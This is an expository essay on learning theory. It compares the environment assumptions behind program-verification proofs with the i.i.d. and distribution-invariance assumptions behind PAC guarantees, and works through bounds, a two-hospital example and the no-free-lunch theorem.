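# The i.i.d. Assumption as a Model of the World in Learning Theory

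## Guarantees about programs and about learned predictors

In machine learning, the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is the premise that the examples a system learns from are independent draws from a single probability distribution. Many of the best-known results in learning theory, the mathematical study of when and how well a system can learn from examples, depend on this premise. They establish that a system that has learned from enough examples will probably make few errors on new cases. This follows only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and people who speak of the i.i.d. assumption usually mean to include this further premise.

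Computer science has an older kind of guarantee, for programs that people write by hand. Since the 1960s, researchers in program verification have tried to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. These proofs also depend on premises about the world, and the role of those premises is easier to see because engineers can list them one by one.

### Specification, program and proof

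Program verification compares a program, which is the set of instructions a computer follows, with a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, illustrates the difference with a milk round. The specification might require one delivery at each store over the shortest possible total distance. The program has to give the actual route, such as driving four blocks north, turning right, stopping at the grocery on the corner, and so on. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification.

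Brian Cantwell Smith, of Xerox's Palo Alto research center and Stanford University, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The American government was then planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield. Smith cites an estimate that its software would need at least ten million lines of code, while verifiers at the time could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. He thought this gap was serious, but his main argument was that even a complete proof about a program of any length leaves open whether the program will do what people want.

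His smallest example is a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires the program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program and proves that it meets the specification. Someone then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14, because the program returns 1 and C for every C. The proof is correct, but the programmer wanted factors other than 1 and C and forgot to specify that. Requiring that neither factor be 1 fixes the specification only partly, because a program that returns −1 and −14 would still satisfy it.

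Smith concluded that such a proof shows that two formal descriptions are compatible, both written by people in much the same way and with much the same chance of error. He proposed to call this "relative consistency", and he thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call it correctness. He still saw some use in the proofs, because programmers who try to construct one have to spell out their assumptions and find many simple bugs in the process.

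### The false alarm at Thule

The programmer who wrote the factoring program left out something they knew. Smith was more troubled by omissions that nobody notices, and he cited a real case of one.

In 1960 the United States had recently installed a radar at Thule, Greenland, the first of three planned Ballistic Missile Early Warning System sites whose beams would together cover the Arctic approaches to North America. The system was meant to alert commanders at least 15 minutes before a missile struck, according to the Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. On October 5 the station indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the certainty of the warning as 99.9 percent. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the alarm put the continental air defense command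 on maximum alert.

The people who conferred about the threat did not believe it. International tension was not particularly high, the equipment was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up what the National Security Archive calls "echoes from the moon". The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to earth. Smith adds that a first attempt to override the fault failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

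Nobody had proved the warning system correct before the accident, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference. The program did what it should have done in the situation its designers had imagined, which did not include the moon, and a specification written by the same designers would have left out the moon too.

Smith drew this as a diagram with the computer, or the program, on the left, the real world on the right, and a model between them. The model, which can be called the *environment model*, is a simplified version of the world, and designers write both the program and its specification in terms of it. Logicians have a precise theory of the left-hand link, called model theory, which explains how descriptions and programs correspond to a model. Program verification grew out of this theory. Smith said that no theory existed for the right-hand link, between the model and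 the world. A proof of correctness concerns only the left-hand link, and in his view systems commonly fail at the right-hand one.

He did not blame designers for using simplified models, since all models are simplified. A model for drug dosing includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music, and a model that included everything would be unusable. The problem is that a computer acts on the world itself, including the parts that the designers left out. For example, some traffic lights change when a metal detector under the road registers a vehicle. Their model of traffic works well for cars, but a cyclist may wait a long time at a red light because the bicycle contains too little iron to register.

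When nobody can test a system in its real setting, as with a defense against nuclear attack, engineers can test it in a simulation. Smith observed that the simulation won't reveal gaps in the model, because engineers build it from that same model. If the model omits the moon, the simulation will too. He put more trust in a long record of use in the real setting, during which the system has room to fail.

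It is also hard to decide how much of the world a specification should cover. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius. If a customer unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it, the interior will get too warm, and any reasonable person would blame the customer. The contract could list the proper conditions of use, but it would always leave some assumptions unstated.

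### Domain knowledge as a premise of the proof

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what customers want a system to achieve, later gave those assumptions a formal role. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who collaborated at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, did much of this work. They started from the premise that customers care about the world and only incidentally about computers. Summarizing their 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", Zave wrote that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

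The 1997 paper distinguishes three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* sets out. A *requirement* states what the customer wants to be true of the environment. *Domain knowledge* describes how the environment behaves without the machine, or in spite of it. A *specification* describes behavior that a programmer can implement directly in order to meet the requirement. Only domain knowledge consists of factual claims, since requirements and specifications express wishes.

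Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, connects the three in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

Here E is the domain knowledge (which Jackson calls "environment assertions"), S is the specification, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction. Jackson distinguishes this from the implication "if E and S, then R". Unless the implication were a truth of logic, it would be another claim about the environment that somebody would have to check. E is written out so that the deduction should need no other knowledge of the environment. Zave and Jackson restated the scheme with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000, and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach it as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023).

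Jackson's example of a lift shows the roles of E, S and R. The requirement R is that a rising car stops within half an inch of its target floor. The computer can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The domain knowledge E is that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor goes off. The specification S can then be to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. Together, E and S imply that the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which satisfies R.

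Now suppose the brake has worn, and the car travels a further 14 inches instead of 8. The sensor comes on at the same point as before, and the computer switches the motor off at the right moment, as S prescribes. The car stops 5.75 inches above the floor, and a passenger trips. An engineer will find no bug in the software and no error in the proof, which showed only that R is true *if* E and S are. One number in E was false, so the proof, though valid, did not guarantee R.

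Something similar happened at Warsaw airport on September 14, 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed in a thunderstorm. The computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds after landing because the braking system had not registered that the aircraft was on the ground. A safety feature also held back reverse thrust, which is catastrophic in the air. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and two people died (Ladkin 1995, *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*). According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, the inquiry found that the braking software had worked as specified. In Jackson's terms, S was satisfied but an assumption in E was false, because the signals the software relied on did not show that the aircraft had landed.

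Engineers find the items in E partly by investigating. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, consider a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, but none when somebody enters, and it can only lock and unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave therefore need facts about the mechanism to get from the requirement to a specification. Pushes and entries alternate, so the computer can limit entries by limiting pushes. Hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the computer has just under that long to lock the barrier once the visitors have used up their coins. Observation could show either of these facts to be false, as Jackson and Zave stress in the case of the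 alternation. If the damping wore out and two visitors could push within half a second of each other, one of them might get in free even though the software met its deadline.

Investigation has limits, however, because E is partly a forecast of the environment once the machine is in operation. Jackson points out that a new system often changes its surroundings, and that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. When engineers predict them wrongly, some of the assertions in E turn out false after the system is in place. Its accuracy also depends on how well its terms fit the things they stand for. An airline's software might treat "flight" as a basic term, though it is unclear whether a canceled flight is a flight, or whether two aircraft can fly the same one. Jackson concludes that the claim that a system will satisfy its requirements can be no more accurate than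 this fit.

In return, the scheme offers a definite list. Anyone who doubts that the lift will stop at the floor can find the 8-inch figure in E and check it by measuring.

### The vocabulary of learning

For many tasks, nobody can write a useful specification. A radiologist can recognize pneumonia on a chest X-ray but could not define it in terms of the brightness of individual pixels. Developers who want a computer to do such a task collect examples instead and use an algorithm to find a rule that fits them.

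Each example consists of an *input*, x, here an X-ray image, and a *label*, y, which is the right answer, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A *predictor*, h, is a function that assigns a label to every input. When it chooses among a few categories, as it does here, it is also called a classifier. The learning algorithm selects h from a set of candidates called the *hypothesis class*, such as all neural networks with a certain layout. It works from a *sample*, a list of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ).

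In the mathematics, these pairs are draws from a *distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of input and label. For X-rays, it specifies how common each kind of image is and how probable pneumonia is given that kind of image. Two distributions matter for a guarantee. The *training distribution*, P, is the one the training examples come from. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the one that cases come from when the system is in use; many papers call it the test or target distribution.

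The *risk* of a predictor is its expected error under a stated distribution. If all errors count equally, this is the probability that the predictor gets a single new case wrong:

risk_P(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from P

and risk_Q(h) is the same with Q in place of P. The subscript is essential. A predictor does not have a risk in itself, as a brick has a weight. It has one risk under P and another under Q, and the two can be far apart.

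Developers cannot calculate risk_P(h) exactly, because they do not know all of P, but they can count the predictor's errors on the training sample. Theorems in learning theory show that, with high probability, risk_P(h) is not much greater than the error rate on that sample, as long as the hypothesis class is not too rich for the number of examples. The error rate on a test sample, which the algorithm did not use in training, is a direct estimate of risk_P(h).

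People who use the system will want to know risk_Q(h). They are going to meet cases from Q.

### Three claims inside the i.i.d. assumption

Between the sample and the cases in use lie three separate claims about the world, which the phrase "i.i.d." tends to run together.

One part of the i.i.d. assumption is that examples are independent, meaning that if the distribution is known, seeing some examples does not help to predict the others. If a hospital contributes a thousand X-rays, ten from each of a hundred patients, the images are not independent because those of the same patient resemble each other. They contain less information about patients in general than X-rays of a thousand different patients would, so a theorem that assumes independence will overstate how much the algorithm could have learned from them.

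The i.i.d. assumption also requires all the examples to share one distribution. If a hospital replaces its scanner halfway through collecting images, the early images come from one distribution and the late ones from another. The examples can come from several sources, as long as the mixture stays the same. Suppose that each image has a 90% chance of coming from one hospital and a 10% chance of coming from a second, whatever its place in the list. Then every image comes from the same distribution, a blend of the two hospitals' distributions.

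The remaining claim, the *distribution-invariance assumption*, is that the examples seen in deployment come from that same distribution, so Q = P. It does not follow from the other two claims, which concern only the sample. For example, developers can train a classifier on an i.i.d. sample of images from one city's patients in one year and then sell it to a clinic in another country.

The claims also differ in how one might check them. Developers can check the sample for repeated patients and compare early images with late ones. Neither check provides evidence about Q, and the cases the system will be used on have usually not occurred yet when developers train it.

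### An example with two hospitals

In an invented example, an X-ray classifier misclassifies 2% of the images from hospital A and 30% of the images from hospital B. Hospital A supplies 90% of the images in the training distribution but only half in deployment, and hospital B supplies the rest. The risk under either distribution is the average of the two error rates, weighted by each hospital's share of the images.

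| | Error rate | Share under P | Contribution to risk under P | Share under Q | Contribution to risk under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points | 50% | 1 point |
| Hospital B | 30% | 10% | 3 points | 50% | 15 points |
| Both | | | 4.8% | | 16% |

Suppose the developers drew their images independently from the 90/10 mixture and set aside 1,000 of them as a test sample. They could expect about 900 of these to come from A, with 18 errors, and about 100 to come from B, with 30 errors. The total of 48 errors, or 4.8%, is an accurate estimate of the risk under P. After the system goes into use, 1,000 images will contain about 500 from A, with 10 errors, and 500 from B, with 150 errors. Users will therefore see about 160 errors, rather than the 48 they would expect from the test result.

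The classifier and its error rate at each hospital are the same in both cases; only the mixture of images has changed. If a is the share of images from hospital A, the risk is 0.02a + 0.30(1 − a) = 0.30 − 0.28a. Shifting ten percentage points of the mixture from A to B therefore adds 2.8 points to the risk, which can range from 2% to 30% depending on the mixture. With a million test images from P, the developers could have estimated the 4.8% risk to within a small fraction of a point, but they would have been no better able to predict the 16% risk under the changed mixture.

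They should have reported the two error rates separately. A reader who knew the mixture in deployment could then have calculated the 16% in advance. But that calculation assumes that the error rate within each hospital will be the same in use as it was in the test, which is again a claim about Q that cannot be checked from the sample.

So the developers' arithmetic and any theorem they relied on were correct, just as the lift engineers' proof was valid. The false premise was a stopping distance of 8 inches in the lift case, and it is Q = P here. Is Q = P the learned system's environment model, as E was the lift's, or is it a different kind of premise?

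## Where the i.i.d. assumption enters a learning guarantee

The proofs behind learning guarantees are short enough to write out, so one can check whether each line depends on the independence of the examples, their shared distribution, or Q = P.

The guarantee is usually *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the learned predictor has a risk of at most ε. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a book review for SIAM News (2013), explains why it needs both tolerances with the example of a learner that tries to work out what a mammal is from a random sample of labeled animals. The sample will probably contain no platypuses or echidnas, and the learner may conclude that all mammals bear live young. That rule is approximately correct because it fails only for the few mammals that lay eggs, and ε allows for this error.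 There is also a tiny chance that every mammal in the sample is a platypus or an echidna. The learner might then decide that mammals must lay eggs, which is not even approximately correct, and δ allows for the chance of drawing such an unrepresentative sample.

### A finite hypothesis class

Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite, with |H| predictors, and one of them is never wrong under P. The algorithm selects any predictor that makes no errors on the n examples in the sample. At least one exists, because the perfect predictor makes no errors. A predictor is *bad* if its risk under P exceeds ε. The algorithm can select a bad predictor only if that predictor happens to get all n examples right.

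1. A bad predictor gets a single example right with probability less than 1 − ε. This is the definition of "bad", applied to an example from P.
2. It gets all n examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Multiplying the probabilities requires *independence*. Using the same factor each time requires a *shared distribution*.
3. The probability that at least one bad predictor gets all n right is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. It holds for any events whatever, so this line assumes nothing about the world.
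4. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), that probability is at most |H|e^(−εn), which is no more than δ as long as n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. This is algebra.
5. With that many examples, risk_P(h) ≤ ε for the selected predictor h, with probability at least 1 − δ.
6. Therefore risk_Q(h) ≤ ε. This line requires *Q = P*, since Q has not appeared before.

Textbooks rarely write out the last line, because they use one symbol for both distributions from the start. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an AI textbook, does at least number the assumption before stating the bound. It assumes that the training and test examples come independently "from the same probability distribution as the population".

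If each rule in a class has 20 yes/no settings, then |H| = 2²⁰, or about a million. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, n must be at least (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05 = 369.4, so 370 examples suffice. A single bad rule has a chance of about six in a billion of getting all 370 examples right, so even a million bad rules are unlikely to include one that does. Doubling the number of rules would add only 14 examples, because |H| enters through its logarithm.

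The effect of a false premise depends on which premise is false. Suppose the 370 examples are X-rays of only 37 patients, ten of each, and any rule treats all ten images of a patient alike. The sample is then equivalent to 37 independent draws. A bad rule could classify all of them correctly with probability up to 0.95³⁷, or about 15%, and with a million rules the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

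A change of distribution within the sample weakens the guarantee less. If the hospital replaced its scanner halfway through collecting the sample, the same proof works with the average of a rule's risks on the two scanners in place of its risk under P, because for a given average the product in line 2 is largest when all its factors are equal. The developers can still conclude that this average is at most 5%, provided one rule in the class is perfect on both scanners. But the risk on the new scanner, the one now in use, could be as high as 10%.

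If Q differs from P, lines 1 to 5 remain exactly as they were, and line 6 has nothing to support it.

### When no predictor is perfect

For most tasks no perfect predictor exists. Two patients with nearly identical X-rays may turn out to have different diagnoses. The algorithm then has to compare error rates on the sample, and the proof has to limit how far such a rate can stray from the risk. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, does this. If the developers fixed a predictor h before they drew the sample, then

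the probability that h's error rate on the sample differs from risk_P(h) by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

To prove it, let Zᵢ be 1 if h gets the i-th example wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and write r for risk_P(h). For any positive number s, the error rate exceeds r by at least ε exactly when the product of the n factors e^(s(Zᵢ − r)) is at least e^(snε). Since the product is positive, Markov's inequality says the probability of this is at most the product's mean divided by e^(snε). Because the examples are *independent*, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Because the examples *share a distribution*, every Zᵢ has the same mean r, and since Zᵢ also lies between 0 and 1, each factor has a mean of at most e^(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε), and choosing s = 4ε makes this e^(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound on the probability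 that the error rate falls below r by at least ε, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

The union bound extends the result to the whole class. With probability at least 1 − δ, all |H| error rates are within ε of the corresponding risks if n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²). For the million rules and the same ε and δ, this comes to 3,833 examples, about ten times as many as before. In return, the developers no longer have to assume that one rule is perfect, though the result is still about risk under P. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that this kind of learning is called "agnostic" because its definition doesn't depend on whether a perfect predictor exists.

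### A held-out test set

Many developers instead measure the error rate on a held-out test sample. The margin of error still comes from Hoeffding's inequality or a similar one, but the union bound is unnecessary because there is only one predictor to test. For 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln(2/0.05)/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points.

The classifier in the two-hospital example made 48 errors on 1,000 test images, an error rate of 4.8%. Adding the margin gives 9.1%, so its developers can certify, with 95% confidence, that its risk is at most about 9%. In deployment, it errs on 16% of images. A sharper formula for low error rates would reduce the certified figure to a little over 6%, which is even further from the error rate in deployment.

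The proof is valid, and its conditions were met because the test images were independent draws from P and the developers had fixed the classifier before they tested it. The mistake is applying a guarantee about P to Q.

More careful testing of the same kind will not uncover this mistake. Developers usually obtain a test set by shuffling all their examples and setting some aside, so the test examples resemble the training examples regardless of what happens outside the collection. Smith observed that simulations cannot reveal what is missing from the model engineers built them from, and the same limit applies here.

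### Infinite classes and an imagined second sample

The union bound is useless for infinite classes and for very large finite ones, which together make up most of the classes people use in practice. A simple example shows how a proof can still work. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) describes a learner who must work out what "medium build" means from the heights and weights of randomly chosen men, each labeled as medium build or not. The true definition is a rectangle on a chart of height and weight, covering weights from 150 to 185 pounds and heights from 5'4" to 6'0". The class consists of all such rectangles, and the algorithm selects the smallest one that contains every man labeled as medium build.

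This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it errs only on men in the gap between the two. We can bound the gap's probability by marking four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4 under P. (If the true rectangle has probability below ε, so does the gap.) If the sample includes a man from every strip, the gap lies within the strips and has probability at most ε. The n draws all miss a particular strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so they miss at least one strip with probability at most 4(1 − ε/4)ⁿ. A sample of (4/ε)ln(4/δ) men is enough to keep this probability at or below δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 480 men.

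The proof shows only that the gap has small probability under P and does not determine where the gap is. In a different population, with many men just under six feet tall, the same gap could contain a large share of the men the rule has to classify.

The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure of richness that works for infinite classes because it does not depend on the number of predictors. This measure, the *VC dimension* d, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2 because they can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rectangles of the kind above have a VC dimension of 4. Once there are more than d points, the number of labelings the class can produce grows slowly. For example, twenty points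 have over a million possible labelings, but rectangles can produce at most 6,196 of them.

To use this fact, we have to replace P, which covers infinitely many possible points, with a finite list, so we imagine drawing a second sample of n examples from P. We again assume that the class contains a perfect predictor.

1. Suppose a bad predictor makes no errors on the real sample. On the imagined sample it would make at least εn/2 errors with probability at least one half, provided n is at least 8/ε. So the probability that some bad predictor survives the real sample is at most twice the probability that some predictor makes no errors on the real sample and at least εn/2 on the imagined one. This uses both *independence* and a *shared distribution*, since the imagined examples are fresh draws from P.
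2. Pair each real example with an imagined one, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. If all 2n examples are independent draws from P, swapping does not change the probability of any outcome. But a predictor that makes εn/2 or more errors on the combined list will have all of them in the second half only if the coins fall the right way for every error, which has a probability of at most 2^(−εn/2).
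3. Predictors that label the 2n points in the same way now count as one. There are at most (2en/d)^d different labelings, where e is the base of natural logarithms and 2n is at least d. By the union bound, the probability that a bad predictor survives is at most 2(2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2).

The last factor shrinks exponentially as n grows, while the number of labelings grows only as a power of n, so the bound goes to zero. Blumer and colleagues calculate that a sufficient sample size is the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε). For the rectangles, this comes to 5,135 examples, compared with 480 from the special argument. They also prove the converse, that no algorithm can learn a class of infinite VC dimension with a sample size that works for every distribution. As in the finite case, the conclusion concerns risk_P(h), so applying it in deployment requires the further assumption that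 Q = P.

### Exchangeability and fading dependence

The coin-tossing step needs only *exchangeability*, which is weaker than i.i.d. and means that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Suppose the second sample is the next n cases the system will meet, rather than an imagined one. If the two batches together are exchangeable, steps 2 and 3 directly limit the probability that a predictor makes no errors on the first batch and many on the second, without using P or Q. Exchangeability across both batches thus replaces all three claims inside i.i.d. here. This assumption is false in the two-hospital example, where images from hospital B are more common in the later batch.

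How much weaker this premise is depends on whether the sequence is finite. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, sets out the classical result on infinite sequences, which bears the name of Bruno de Finetti. Under a mild technical condition, *de Finetti's theorem* states that the distribution R of any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. distributions:

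R = ∫ D^∞ μ(dD)

Here D is a possible distribution for a single example, D^∞ is the distribution of an endless series of independent draws from D, and μ assigns a weight to each possible D. The sequence behaves as if one distribution had been chosen at random according to μ and every example had then been drawn independently from it. For example, a hospital might toss a coin to choose between two scanners and use the chosen one for every image. The first images help to predict later ones because they show which scanner was chosen, so the images are independent only once the scanner is known.

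Vovk adds that no statistical test can distinguish the two premises for infinite sequences. A test rejects a premise when an event occurs that would be very improbable if the premise were true, and any event that is improbable under every i.i.d. distribution is just as improbable under every mixture of them.

A finite exchangeable sequence, unlike an infinite one, need not be a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. If a red marble and a blue marble are drawn one at a time from a bag, the two orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but the colors never match. If the draws were i.i.d. with a probability p of red, the colors would match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is at least one half for every p, so mixing different values of p cannot bring it below one half. Vovk worked on this difference in the 1980s as a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability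 theory, who thought only finite sequences mattered for connecting the theory to reality. The difference also matters in machine learning, because conformal prediction, a method for attaching a reliable margin of error to each prediction, needs only exchangeability.

Other theorems weaken independence to a *mixing condition*, which requires the dependence between two stretches of a series to fade as the gap between them grows. They apply to data such as a patient's hourly pulse readings, which are neither independent nor exchangeable because neighboring readings resemble each other more than distant ones do. If readings ten hours apart are nearly independent, one can keep every tenth reading and use the proof for a finite class almost unchanged. The 370 examples then take 3,700 hours to collect, and the remaining dependence adds a small amount to δ. These theorems usually still require the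 readings to have the same distribution at every hour, and a hospital that applies the result to next year's patients still needs Q = P.

### What "distribution-free" means

Theorists often call PAC bounds "distribution-free" because the sample size they require doesn't depend on the distribution P. The bounds still assume that the examples are drawn i.i.d. from P, but developers don't have to know anything about P to use them. None of the formulas above for a sufficient n contains P, so 370 examples suffice for the million rules whether P is the distribution of X-rays in Boston or of tax returns in Belgium.

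Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the model allows any distribution but keeps it fixed. The distribution can be arbitrary because little may be known about the settings in which a learner will have to perform. It is fixed because what a learner picks up may be useful only in an environment like the one where it learned. For example, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may get no benefit from this in a rain forest.

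In SIAM News, Davis points out that the learner needs no prior assumption about the distribution because "probably" and "approximately" in the guarantee refer to the same distribution. He imagines a distribution that selects platypuses and echidnas 99.9% of the time. A learner with a sample from it will probably conclude that mammals lay eggs, and under that distribution the rule is approximately correct. Anyone who used the rule to identify mammals at an ordinary zoo would misclassify nearly all of them.

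The theorem states that for every distribution P, a large enough sample from P probably leads to a low risk under P. Even a large sample from P may not lead to a low risk under a different distribution Q. If a predictor is wrong on even one possible input, its risk is 100% under a Q that always produces that input.

### The premise from Bernoulli to Bartlett and Williamson

Jacob Bernoulli assumed i.i.d. observations when he stated his law of large numbers. Vovk relates that Leibniz was already objecting in letters to Bernoulli that causes, and therefore probabilities, change. For the premise that training and test data come from one distribution, *Prospective Learning* (2022) cites work by Glivenko and Cantelli from 1933, Vapnik and Chervonenkis from 1971, and Leslie Valiant from 1984. It calls such similarity between past and future the "dogma of much of machine learning".

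Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in their 1971 paper when the sample frequencies of all events in a class come close to their probabilities simultaneously. They assumed that the sample was drawn independently from the same distribution that defines those probabilities. "Predictor h errs" is an event of this kind, so their result applies to learning under the same assumption.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, made computing time part of the question of what can be learned. His learner receives positive examples of a concept, drawn from a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature", and can ask whether a given case belongs to the concept. The learned rule must never accept a case outside the concept, but it may reject a small fraction of the positive cases. Valiant measures this fraction under the same distribution that supplies the examples. The PAC model as now taught usually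 leaves out the learner's questions and permits errors in both directions. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) studies the original version.

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that contains a great many marbles of S different types. He proves that after 2h(S + ln h) draws, the types not yet drawn make up at most 1/h of the marbles, with a probability of failure of at most 1/h. For ten types and a 1% limit on both quantities, 2,922 draws are enough, however common or rare each type is. If the missing types still made up at least 1% of the urn after all those draws, then every draw had at least a 1% chance of producing a new type, yet fewer than ten did, which is very improbable in 2,922 draws.

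However, the 1% is a share of the marbles in that urn. If the next marbles come from another urn where the missing types are common, the person will keep drawing marbles of unfamiliar types, and the calculation puts no limit on how many.

Valiant named this premise the Invariance Assumption in his 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*. Bartlett and Williamson (1991) had already called it the "distribution-invariance assumption" in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*. They distinguished it from the "distribution-independence assumption", which requires an algorithm to succeed under every distribution. They thought this requirement demands too much of the algorithm, because it includes distributions that no one would consider reasonable. They also called distribution-invariance unrealistic, since it assumes too much about the world, and gave bounds on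 the number of examples needed when the training and test distributions differ. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) go further in *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings*, arguing that true data-generating distributions do not exist.

### The hypothesis class as a second premise

Even if all three claims in the i.i.d. assumption hold, examples alone are not enough to learn from. Sutherland's version of the *no-free-lunch theorem* makes this precise. Suppose the VC dimension of H is at least twice the number of examples, n. Then for any learning algorithm that selects from H, there is a distribution under which some predictor in H is perfect but the algorithm's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

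The proof takes 2n inputs that H can label in every possible way, makes them equally probable, and labels each one by tossing a fair coin. The sample contains at most n of them. On the others, the algorithm's prediction is right with probability one half, because their labels are independent of the sample. A new case is one of these unseen inputs with probability at least one half, so the expected risk, averaged over all labelings, is at least 1/4. Some labeling therefore has an expected risk of at least 1/4. Under that labeling, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, since otherwise its expected value would be less than (6/7)(1/8) + 1/7 = 1/4.

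In this proof, the algorithm fails even though the examples are i.i.d. and the new cases come from the same distribution, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the labels it hasn't. In the earlier proofs, the hypothesis class connected the two. With 20 yes/no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. If H contains every way of labeling them, the theorem applies to samples of up to 524,288 examples. If H contains only a million rules, one of which is correct, 370 examples are enough for a risk of 5%. The reduction comes entirely from the assumption that the correct rule is among the million.

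This premise is also a claim about the world. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a textbook on the subject, says that the book takes the class as given and assumes that something in it captures the target exactly. Servedio justifies this kind of assumption by pointing out that learning requires some regularity in the data, since nobody could predict labels set by a fresh coin toss each time. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents Valiant's theorem for finite classes as progress on the problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed.

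Sutherland is more reserved. She cites David Wolpert's related result that, averaged over all possible worlds, every algorithm does equally well on inputs outside the sample. She argues that VC theory cannot show which class of rules to choose, because it measures only how varied the rules in a class are, and a class of bizarre rules can be as small as a class of sensible ones. But she denies that all algorithms are equally good in practice, because the actual world is not uniformly random and experience shows that some classes work better than others.

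Developers can check the choice of class H before deployment. If H contains no good predictor, then with enough examples even the best one will make many errors on the sample. Developers can tell from the size or VC dimension of H whether it is too rich for the number of examples, and they can use a held-out test to check whether the selected predictor does well anyway. All of these checks can pass even when Q differs from P.

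## Whether the i.i.d. assumption is an environment model

The lift engineers' proof and the X-ray developers' guarantee are each deduced from a premise about the world that the deduction does not test. In this respect, the i.i.d. assumption, taken to include Q = P, serves as an environment model.

In other respects the two premises differ a good deal:

| | Environment model (E) | i.i.d. assumption, including Q = P |
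|---|---|---|
| Claim about the world | Particular facts, such as "the car travels 8 inches after the motor goes off" | New cases come independently from the distribution that produced the sample, whatever it is |
| Who writes it down | Engineers, item by item, for each system | Theorists, once, for all systems; developers only choose where to collect examples |
| Whether data can refute it | Yes, often with one measurement | Only statistically, and Q = P only with cases from deployment |
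| Effect of one counterexample | The item is false, and the proof does not cover that case | Usually none, since the bound allows for errors and a strange case may just be rare |
| What is left of the guarantee when the premise is false | Nothing where E is false, until engineers correct the item and repeat the deduction | If only Q = P is false, the bound on risk under P, but none on risk under Q |

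A single measurement of 14 inches refutes the lift engineers' figure of 8, but a single X-ray from hospital B can't refute Q = P, because 10% of the images under P come from there. If 50 of the next 100 images came from B, the developers could be confident that the mixture had changed, since the probability of this under P is less than 10⁻²². Vovk calls the idea behind such tests Cournot's principle. The tests always have some chance of error, and the developers can't test Q = P until they have cases from Q.

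In both examples, a slightly false premise does little harm. The lift meets its requirement as long as the car travels between 7.75 and 8.75 inches after the motor goes off, and moving one percentage point of the mixture from hospital A to hospital B adds only 0.28 points to the risk. But the engineers can work out the lift's tolerance from E, which includes the stopping distance. "Q = P" does not refer to hospitals, so nobody could learn from it that the hospitals' shares matter and, say, the day of the week does not.

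### Deductions from a premise about the world

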